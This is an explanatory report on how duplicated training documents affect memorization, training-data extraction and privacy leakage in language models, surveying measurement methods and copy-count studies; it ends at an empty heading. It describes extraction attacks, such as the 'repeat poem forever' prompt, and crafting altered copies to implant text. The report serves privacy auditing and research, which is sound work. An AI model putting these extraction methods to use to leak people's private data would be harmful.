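# How Duplicated Training Documents Affect Memorization, Extraction and Privacy in Language Models

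## What duplicates, memorization and extraction are

Training data contains duplicates when the same text, or nearly the same text, appears in it more than once. Text collected from the web contains many such copies. Language models can store passages of their training data and reproduce them word for word, and they do this far more often with passages that are repeated in the data. Deduplication means finding repeated text and keeping only one copy, or fewer copies. Developers deduplicate partly because training on less data takes less computation, and partly in the hope that the model will leak less of its training data.

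### How a model learns from text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". To produce a longer text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers inside it.

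Training sets those numbers. The developer assembles a training corpus, which may run to trillions of tokens, and a program works through it in batches. At each position in a passage, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context. One full pass through the corpus is an epoch. The basic procedure doesn't check whether a passage has appeared before, so a text that occurs a thousand times in the corpus is trained on a thousand times per epoch, and each repetition adjusts the parameters to make the same tokens more probable.

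Raising each token's probability matters because the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, its chance of producing the full passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, the chance is about 60%.

### Why the same text turns up so often

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose crawlers repeatedly visit the same addresses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of state-media articles, holds 79 million English articles, but keeping only the latest capture of each address leaves 21 million. FineWeb, the web corpus behind it, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. In the other languages, the same step removed only 2 million of 39 million articles, so the share of repeat captures can differ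 widely between parts of one corpus.

Websites also copy from each other. Mirror sites carry the same page under another header, and newspapers print the same agency report. Two sentences in a news dataset are identical except that one opens with the dateline "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". Other pages are generated from a template. A travel site in another dataset has a page selling flights from Halifax to Basel and a page selling flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, and the two differ only in the places, a month and the number of flights a week. Even pages on unrelated subjects share text. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists navigation bars, copyright notices, quoted passages and code snippets. Software licences and bot replies are also repeated.

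Digitized library collections also contain duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, draws on the Internet Archive, which holds several editions and reprints of the same work. Its sources included scans that Google had uploaded three times and newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under several identifiers.

Developers then add copies themselves, sometimes by accident. *Zyda* (2024) merged several public datasets and found roughly 90 million duplicated documents in one of them, the Pile. Only 35% of the duplicates came from the Pile; the rest came from the other datasets, several of which draw on the same sources. The Pile's makers also deliberately included certain sources more than once to give them more weight. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 139 million of the Pile's documents fall into 64.6 million groups of identical text.

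### How much duplication researchers have found

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues published the best-known counts of duplicates, covering four English datasets then in common use. They searched for whole documents that nearly match another and, separately, for strings of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once.

| Dataset | Contents | Training examples that are near-duplicates | Training tokens inside a repeated 50-token string |
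|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences of news commentary | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English part) | Wikipedia pages | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The low figure for repeated strings in LM1B is a poor measure of how repetitive that dataset is, because nine in ten of its examples are shorter than the 50 tokens needed for a match.

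Some texts are repeated far more often than average. One 61-word piece of garbled advertising about wedding design ideas occurs 61,036 times in C4. Lee and colleagues trained their own models on C4 for two epochs, in steps of 4,800 documents, so about four copies of this text appeared in every five steps. A text offering an "HD wallpaper" for download occurs 40,340 times. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933.

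These numbers are striking because both C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated. The C4 pipeline computed a hash of every paragraph (a short code that is the same for identical text) and dropped any paragraph whose hash had already appeared. This missed sentences repeated within otherwise different paragraphs. The RealNews pipeline hashed only the first 100 characters of each article, so it missed copies with different openings, such as two copies of a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia, one of which began with a photo caption.

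Those datasets are small and old by present standards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model whose web text came from 104 crawls. Discarding spam, very short pages and other unsuitable text left 38.7 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates reduced it to 9.8 billion. Cutting repeated strings out of the remaining pages brought the total to 9.7 billion, a quarter of the number before deduplication. The team then deliberately repeated some documents, and those it rated best could appear up to seven times. A developer who describes a corpus as deduplicated may therefore still have trained on several copies of the same page.

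### Four kinds of copy

Whether a search finds a copy depends on how the copy differs from the original. The table shows an invented sentence in four forms.

| Kind of copy | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The lighthouse at Hallan Point opened in 1871 and has 214 steps. |
| Near-duplicate or fuzzy duplicate | The old lighthouse at Hallan Point opened in 1871 and has 214 stairs. |
| Format-shifted copy | The light- house at Hallan Pomt opened in I87l and has 2l4 steps. |
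| Semantic duplicate | Visitors to Hallan Point climb 214 steps to the top of a light that dates from 1871. |

An exact duplicate matches the original token for token, and a single changed token is enough to break the match.

"Near-duplicate" and "fuzzy duplicate" describe similar changes at different scales. A near-duplicate is a document that shares most of its short word sequences with another document, as the two flight pages do. A fuzzy duplicate is a copy of a passage with some of the tokens replaced, inserted, dropped or reordered. Two long articles can each contain a fuzzy duplicate of the same paragraph and have nothing else in common, in which case comparing whole documents will not pair them. Fuzzy duplicates can also differ considerably from the original. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) made some by replacing about a third of the tokens in a passage.

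A format-shifted copy is the same text after it has passed through another file format, extraction tool or medium. A person reading the third line of the table sees the original sentence with some scanning errors, but software that compares tokens can match little of it to the original. *Wieszcz-XIX* ran a standard near-duplicate search over 298,102 documents and removed only 418, or 0.225% of the corpus by size. It warns that a clean transcription of a book and a scan in period spelling share so little at the token level that the search cannot connect them. The 0.225% therefore includes only the copies the search could detect, and the corpus may well contain more.

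A semantic duplicate has the same meaning as another text but different wording, as in a paraphrase or a translation. *CuraWeb* (2026) built a web corpus by first removing near-duplicates, which cut 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. A search by meaning then removed another 19.4% of what was left. That percentage depends on how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. Semantic duplicates may matter little to a novelist worried about copied prose, but they matter to someone whose medical diagnosis is in the corpus, because a paraphrase can still reveal the diagnosis.

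### Four terms for what a model does with a text

Suppose the lighthouse sentence is in a training corpus, and someone wants to know what became of it.

Memorization is a property of the trained model, present before anyone types a prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) says a model has memorized a training text if it gives that exact text an unusually high probability. For example, if a model gives "1871" a 90% probability after the words "The lighthouse at Hallan Point opened in", it must have stored something, since general knowledge of English or of lighthouses gives no reason to prefer that year. Cooper and Grimmelmann instead define a text as memorized when it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model.

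Extraction means prompting a model to obtain text it has memorized. For example, someone types "The lighthouse at Hallan Point" to get the rest of the sentence, and the model supplies it. Regurgitation is any output of memorized text, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. If a tourist asks for a few lines about a stretch of coast and the answer contains the same sentence word for word, the model has regurgitated it.

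Much of the dispute between the *New York Times* and OpenAI is about this difference. The newspaper's December 2023 complaint showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with a few scattered changes. OpenAI answered that the prompts were adversarial and not typical use. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that if an article comes out nearly intact, the model had already stored it during training, whatever the prompter's motive.

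In membership inference, the tester already has the lighthouse sentence and wants to know whether it was in the corpus. As *TRAP* (2026) describes the method, the tester computes a score for the sentence from the model's outputs or probabilities and answers yes if the score passes a threshold. The model does not need to output any stored text, and the answer is a guess that can be wrong in either direction.

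A model may have memorized a sentence that no known prompt will reliably bring out, and a failed extraction does not show that the sentence was missing from the corpus. Cooper and colleagues also count a text as a member of the corpus if only a near-duplicate of it is there, because the model has still been trained on the content. Deduplication normally keeps one copy, so the lighthouse sentence still counts as a member of the corpus afterwards, even if it has become much harder to extract.

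Matching output does not prove memorization either. A capable model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. In a less obvious case, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab gave Pythia 6.9B, an open model, the start of a list of medical abbreviations from a passage that occurs only once in its training data, and the model completed the list exactly. A version of the model saved before training reached that passage completed the list the same way. The model could work out what standard abbreviations stand for without having stored that list.

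### Harmful and useful memorization

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, sort the risks of memorization into copyright, privacy and test contamination, where a model scores well because it has stored the answers. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and courts have split on the copyright question of whether a model itself can contain a copy of a work. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain the pictures at issue. Contamination occurs in older datasets such as RealNews, where 14.35% of the articles set aside for testing had a near-duplicate among the articles used for training.

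Users want models to memorize some text. A model needs to remember facts to answer factual questions, and it should reproduce a famous line exactly when asked for it. Most models with around seven billion parameters can complete the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Lee and colleagues distinguish memorized phone numbers, which are undesirable, from common phrases, which are harmless, and quotations by public figures, which a model arguably should know. Their experiments treated all of these alike, and much of the memorized text they examined was fairly innocuous, a good deal of it advertising. They also note that deduplication can delete attributions but leave the attributed content, because attributions often repeat across pages.

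## How to measure what a model has memorized

An auditor who has both a model and its training data can give the model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. Most other tests refine this one, some to catch memorized text that it misses and others to rule out text that the model could have predicted without memorizing it.

### Discoverable extraction

Researchers call the standard version of this test discoverable extraction. The auditor takes a 100-token passage from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, the prefix. The model generates 50 more, and the passage counts as extracted if they exactly match its last 50 tokens, the suffix. The software uses greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step, so a given prefix always produces the same continuation. Running the test on thousands of passages gives an extraction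 rate, which many developers report when they release a model.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) cites studies with prefixes of 32 to 500 tokens, so two published rates may not be comparable. The suffix also has to be long enough for a match to be evidence of memorization. According to *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), researchers tend to accept a minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

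The test suits models that simply continue a text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) contrasts these with chatbots, which developers train to reply in conversation. A chatbot might respond to a prefix with a question about what the user wants to know, even if it has memorized every word that follows.

Greedy decoding can also miss a memorized passage. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right and then ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked token instead, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Choosing the correct token at that step would have produced the whole passage, because the model then ranked the correct token first at every later step.

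### Probabilistic extraction

Most products pick each token partly at random, favoring more probable ones, so it matters how often the stored text comes out. Hayes and colleagues therefore use probabilistic extraction, which measures the probability that the model produces the exact suffix. Without generating any text, the software runs the full 100-token passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each of the 50 suffix tokens given the tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. Studies often compute this for top-k sampling with k = 40, where the software chooses only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. For the Pythia passage above, the result was 16.2%, or about one exact copy in every six attempts.

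Suppose p is the probability of getting the suffix in one attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one exact copy is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, the probability that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one copy is about 63%. Reaching 90% takes at least log(0.1) / log(0.99) attempts, or about 230.

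The number of attempts an auditor should allow for depends on the content. Someone trying to extract a credit card number can check each candidate against an outside source, so one success in a thousand attempts may be enough to do harm. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no universal limit. Studies that report a yes-or-no answer often use a minimum probability of 0.001.

The choice of test can greatly change the measured extraction rate. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in Pythia's training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% with Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But the greedy rate overstates the risk from a user who samples only a few times. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3% of the emails had a 50% chance of appearing.

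The two tests can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts. An auditor who compares two models by greedy decoding alone could misjudge which is safer.

### Near-verbatim extraction

A continuation with a single wrong comma fails both tests described so far. Near-verbatim extraction allows small differences, usually up to a fixed number of token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements). Cooper and colleagues illustrate all four combinations, each test with exact and near-verbatim matching, using a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and the model Llama 1 13B. The greedy continuation ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so it was not an exact match.

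| Test | Question | Result for the *Gatsby* passage |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, verbatim | Is the greedy continuation exactly the suffix? | No |
| Greedy, near-verbatim | Is it within a few edits of the suffix? | Yes, one edit away |
| Probabilistic, verbatim | How probable is the exact suffix? | 14.3% |
| Probabilistic, near-verbatim | How probable is any continuation within a few edits? | At least 35.8% |

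The last figure adds up the probabilities of only three of the many possible continuations. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from the original in at most two places, which is too many to score. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples.

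*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by searching only the most probable continuations. At each step, the search starts with 20 partial continuations, extends each in 40 ways using its most probable next tokens, and keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last step, it considers all 800, discards those that differ too much from the true suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound because the search may miss other close matches. The procedure takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

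For one *Gatsby* passage with a near-verbatim probability of about 1%, the search recovered 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, while 20 samples produced no match. The method extracted 2.57% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, compared with 1.42% when only exact matches counted. Some passages had a verbatim probability of zero but a near-verbatim probability above 85%. Such passages are as much of a copyright or privacy problem as exact copies.

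### Canaries

Before training a model, a developer can plant an artificial text called a canary in the data, such as the sentence "The locker code is 4071", and later test whether the model has memorized it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) introduced a canary test, which Hayes and colleagues describe in terms of the number of guesses an attacker would need.

For the locker code, the developer computes the model's probability for the sentence with each of the 10,000 possible codes and sorts the codes from most to least probable. If the planted code comes first, an attacker working down the list would guess it on the first try. If the model has stored nothing about the code, its position is random and averages about 5,000. The other 9,999 codes therefore show what the model would do without memorization, a built-in comparison that extraction tests on natural text lack.

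Canaries are useful for studying duplication because the developer controls the number of copies and can plant one random code once and another a hundred times. The developer can plant them before deduplication to check whether that step removes the copies, or afterwards to measure how a given number of copies affects the model. The method can't be used on a model that someone else has already trained, and a model may not memorize random codes the way it memorizes ordinary prose.

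### Membership inference and the AUC

The simplest score for membership inference is the probability the model gives the text, but predictable text scores high whether or not it was in the training data. When Carlini and colleagues ranked text by this score in an early extraction study, the top results included the numbers from 1 to 100 and repetitions of "I love you". They then kept only text whose probability was unexpectedly high given its probability under a smaller model or how much a file-compression program could shrink it.

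Researchers often summarize a membership test with its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of training texts (members) that the test correctly flags against the share of other texts (non-members) that it wrongly flags, as the score threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every member outscores every non-member.

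A model can leak seriously even when the AUC is low. Suppose a model has memorized 1% of its training texts so strongly that they outscore every non-member, while the other 99% score like non-members. The AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505, barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give. But if the auditor sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of non-members pass, about 1.1% of members pass, eleven times as many as with guessing. An auditor should therefore report the result at a low false-positive rate as well as the AUC, and should separate texts by number of copies.

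A high AUC can also be misleading. If the members date from 2021 and the non-members from 2024, a test may separate them by subject and vocabulary without detecting any memorization. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, cite a critique of membership inference research that found similar differences in existing test sets.

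### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu and colleagues also question how researchers decide what was in the training data. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. In their definition, a text is a member of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with any training text, so whether it counts depends on the n the researcher picks.

To test this definition, they trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of documents and collected every sequence for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences this way. They deleted these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

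When they deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the sequences. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models still completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers then searched the training data for a random selection of the sequences that the models could still complete after deletion. They found near-duplicates of every one, and none of the completions appeared to be the model's own invention.

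They also showed that someone could exploit the definition on purpose. They took a recent text the models could not have seen and created as many as 2,000 copies, randomly replacing about half the tokens in each. After further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original word for word.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that extraction is unreliable. They count near-duplicates as members, so they regard these completions as memorization. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues describe many of the surviving sequences as members under a different definition and mainly criticize n-gram matching.

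Counting near-duplicates as members can still miss copies that a model learned from. Cooper and colleagues allow five edits in 50 tokens in their near-verbatim tests on books, but a copy with half its tokens replaced has about 25. That limit would exclude the altered copies, even though the model learned the text from them. An auditor who finds no match in the training data therefore can't conclude that the model generated the passage without learning it from a copy.

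### Matched comparisons

A test can also overestimate memorization by counting text that was only predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports an extreme case, in which the prompt asks the model to repeat a passage. OLMo 2 32B Instruct exactly reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written after that data ended, which it could not have memorized.

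The same problem affected a more serious method, which searches for a strange prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the method counts the sentence as memorized. Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because its training had ended years earlier.

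Some earlier studies checked their results against unseen text. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails, which were in the training data, with 10,000 unseen emails from a spam-filtering dataset. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of being generated at least once, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. But one collection may be more predictable than the other, and the researchers didn't use the comparison to set the threshold for calling an email memorized.

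Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a formal procedure, which they call a conformal test:

1. Choose the texts to test and collect N controls, which are texts of the same source, format and length that were not in the training data.
2. Fix the prompts, the decoding method, the score and an acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at any scores.
3. Score every control and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
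4. Compute α × (N + 1), round down to a whole number K, and take the K-th highest control score as the threshold.
5. Score each text in exactly the same way. Claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold, and otherwise make no claim.

With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so a text has to beat the fifth-highest control. If the text were an unseen one like the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five and produces a false claim is therefore at most 5 in 5,001. This guarantee covers one text at a time, so an auditor who tests 5,000 unseen texts should still expect about five false claims.

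The comparison used OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate from the controls was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and one control, which turned out to contain older text that the model had probably seen.

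Short matches are weak evidence of memorization because many short phrases are easy to guess. To hold false positives to 0.1%, the probabilistic test had to require a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token suffix, but only 0.0000089 for a 50-token suffix. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the test identified 2.64% of passages as memorized with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token suffixes. The common fixed minimum of 0.001 is more than a hundred times higher than this 50-token threshold, so it misses some memorized text.

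The result depends on the controls. If they are less predictable than the texts under test, the threshold is too low and the test wrongly labels more texts as memorized. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold is too high and the test misses memorized text. The researchers found older text in 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the measured rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

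A single book has no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compare it with a later book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They score every overlapping 50-token stretch of both books and remove quotations of older works from the later one, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The highest score among the later book's remaining, unseen passages becomes the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B and four pairs of books, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even the lowest threshold, a probability of 10⁻²⁷ over 50 tokens, is equivalent to about 29% per token.

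Such a passage may be memorized, but nobody will get it by ordinary sampling. If each attempt has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing it, a 95% chance of getting at least one copy requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it exceeds the threshold and can be generated within a realistic number of attempts. They use 100,000 as an example. The book thresholds also lack a guaranteed false-positive rate, because each depends on the highest score in one comparison book.

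Good controls don't always exist. For Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, an auditor would have no new stories by him to use, and would have to compare them with other unseen mysteries and report that the match is looser. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, offer a check that needs no unseen text. They compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after randomly chosen prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" may be a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but it is a common placeholder name in many other contexts, so its high probability there is not by itself evidence of memorization.

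By this measure, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would label memorized in the largest Llama and OPT models were statistically common. The measure agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71) with a more direct method that trains one model with a passage and another without it. That comparison covered only 50 passages, because each one required another training run. The measure can also misclassify some duplicated text. A copyright notice that follows thousands of different pages could count as common even if the model memorized it because of those copies.

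### What a failed extraction does not show

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, an auditor who makes 100 attempts will still miss it 37% of the time. More attempts make a miss less likely, but only for the prompts the auditor tries. Nasr and colleagues, for example, extracted training text from a deployed chatbot by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever, a prompt unrelated to the text that came out.

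A score below the threshold in a matched comparison isn't evidence against memorization. The test limits how often an auditor wrongly claims memorization, but not how often memorized text goes undetected. With a particular prompt and decoding method, a memorized passage might score no higher than an unseen one.

An audit that extracts nothing from a sample can still miss many extractable passages in the full corpus. If an auditor tests 5,000 randomly chosen passages and extracts none, the true extraction rate for that procedure could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. In a corpus of a billion passages, that would be 600,000 passages.

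## How leakage grows with the number of copies

A text with many copies in the training data is more likely to leak than a text with one, but how fast leakage grows with the number of copies is harder to establish. A developer who cuts a text from a hundred copies to ten, or from ten to one, needs to know how much this reduces leakage and whether a single remaining copy can still leak.

In the early studies, researchers counted the copies that happened to be in existing models' training data. In more recent experiments, researchers insert texts a chosen number of times and train new models on the result.

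### Text that models generate without a prompt

An attacker without access to the training data can generate a large amount of text from a model and search it for passages that look memorized. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of copies affects each step of this attack. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, most of them trained on OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte collection of web pages. They counted the exact copies of every 100-character sequence in the training data. They then generated text from the models and recorded how often sequences with each number of copies appeared, scaling the results to an output as large as the training data.

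If a model replayed its training data at random and generated as much text as it was trained on, it would produce a sequence with 10 copies about 10 times. The tested models generated sequences far less often than this, especially sequences with few copies, but the frequency rose much faster than the number of copies. On average, they generated a sequence with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the same rate of growth held at every copy count, the frequency would grow with the cube of the number of copies, and halving the copies would cut it to an eighth.

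The curve kept its shape when the researchers changed the sequence length, model size or sampling method. A larger model produced more training text at every copy count, as did sampling methods that favor the most probable tokens. Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled this output at every copy count, while the cubic estimate gives an eightfold rise for doubling the copies. Both changes double how often the model trains on the duplicated text, but extra epochs also repeat everything else, so the text's share of the training data stays the same. This may explain the smaller rise.

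The attacker still has to recognize the memorized passages. Kandpal and colleagues tested how well three membership scores that correct for predictable text could separate generated sequences that matched the training data from 25,000 that did not. The AUC reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies but was close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, for sequences with only one copy.

The result is less reassuring at a low false-positive rate. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-matching sequences, the best score still flagged 10% of single-copy sequences, a hundred times the rate of guessing, and up to 60% of sequences with many copies. But only about one generated sequence in a thousand matched the training data, so if all the matches were single-copy texts, the attacker would get about ten false alarms for each correct detection.

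### Text that models complete when prompted

An auditor who has the training data can use a stronger test. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-Neo models with the start of passages from the Pile, their training data, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Because a random sample would have contained very few heavily duplicated passages, the researchers drew 1,000 passages at each length from each of many narrow bands of copy counts, up to about 900 copies, for a total of roughly 500,000.

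"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" reports a log-linear relationship between the number of copies and the share of passages extracted. Multiplying the number of copies by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed number of percentage points to that share, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 5 to 50. The share also rose log-linearly with model size and prompt length. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

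These percentages describe a sample deliberately filled with duplicates. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the 6-billion-parameter model but not from GPT-2 XL, which was trained on a different collection. They also used GPT-2 XL to check for predictable text in the main experiment, where it completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

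Other model families followed the curve less closely. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model, which learns to fill in missing tokens instead of continuing a text, memorized 3.5% of texts with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5 models were more likely to memorize texts with 138 to 158 copies than texts with 159 to 196. The researchers found that the texts in the 138-to-158 group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

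The OPT models were trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Deduplication could explain this gap, but the OPT data also differed in other ways, and Carlini and colleagues could not inspect it to find out which difference mattered.

### Why the two curves differ

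Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a text appeared in samples from a model, while Carlini and colleagues counted how many texts a model reproduced from a prompt with greedy decoding. If extra copies raise a model's probability for every token of a 50-token passage from 52% to 60%, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of about (0.60 / 0.52)⁵⁰, or nearly 1,300. The passage will then appear far more often in samples. But a token with a probability above 50% is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding produces the full passage in both cases, and the result of the prompted test does not change.

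In the prompted test, the share of passages extracted also can't exceed 100%. The test supplies the start of each passage, which an unprompted model has to produce by chance. Someone who already has the first paragraph of a text may therefore be able to extract the rest easily, even if the text almost never appears in ordinary output.

Which curve to use depends on who might extract the text. For an attacker who samples without knowing the text, cutting it from ten copies to one removes nearly all of the leakage. A newspaper testing a model on its own articles can supply long prompts, and in that test reducing the number of copies lowers the share of articles that can be extracted, but some still can be. Carlini and colleagues extracted some passages that had only a few copies and concluded that deduplication would not prevent all leakage.

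Both studies are limited because they did not control how many copies of each text were in the training data. Texts that occur hundreds of times on the web tend to be licences, menus and templates, which a model might learn easily even from a few copies. Counts of exact copies also leave out slightly altered ones, which contribute to memorization too.

### Copies assigned at random

Wei and colleagues randomly decided how many copies of each text to insert into the training data, so that they could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself. Their Hubble models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, the team trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same web text with insertions. The texts included passages from books and Wikipedia,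 biographies, chats and test questions, and most were assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies.

The texts with zero copies are controls from the same sources as the inserted texts, so a difference between the two groups can't be due to subject, style or date. The web corpus was already deduplicated, and the team also removed 7,540 documents that matched texts it planned to insert, so the true copy counts were close to the intended ones. The insertions together made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models with insertions did as well on general tests as the models without them.

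**Corpus size.** With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. A text with 64 copies appears about once per 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once per 7.8 billion in the larger one. Measuring risk therefore requires the size of the corpus as well as the number of copies.

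Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and recommend it alongside deduplication. Dilution works only if the number of copies stays fixed while the corpus grows, and adding more crawls of the same websites will probably add more copies of the sensitive text. In the experiment, the larger corpus also meant training on five times as many tokens, which is a lot of extra compute to protect a text that deduplication could reduce to one copy.

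To test the effect of timing, the team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts only during a particular half or quarter of training. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than one trained on the same copies spread throughout training.

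Text seen late in training has less time to be overwritten, but this may not fully explain why timing affects memorization. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted texts while continuing the training of Pythia models saved at different stages. Models from later stages were more likely to memorize the insertions, which suggests that a better-trained model also stores new text more readily. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just “Fix it in Post”*, a position paper on the study of training, recount that an early test found no effect of timing, but that later work with better methods found one.

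Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early in training. A developer can only do this with data it has identified as sensitive, and it could usually just delete the private documents it finds. Early placement is more useful for an entire source, such as a forum archive, that the developer wants to keep but considers risky.

When both were trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model from the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. A number of copies that appears harmless in a small trial model may therefore be too many for the full-size model.

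### How many copies are enough

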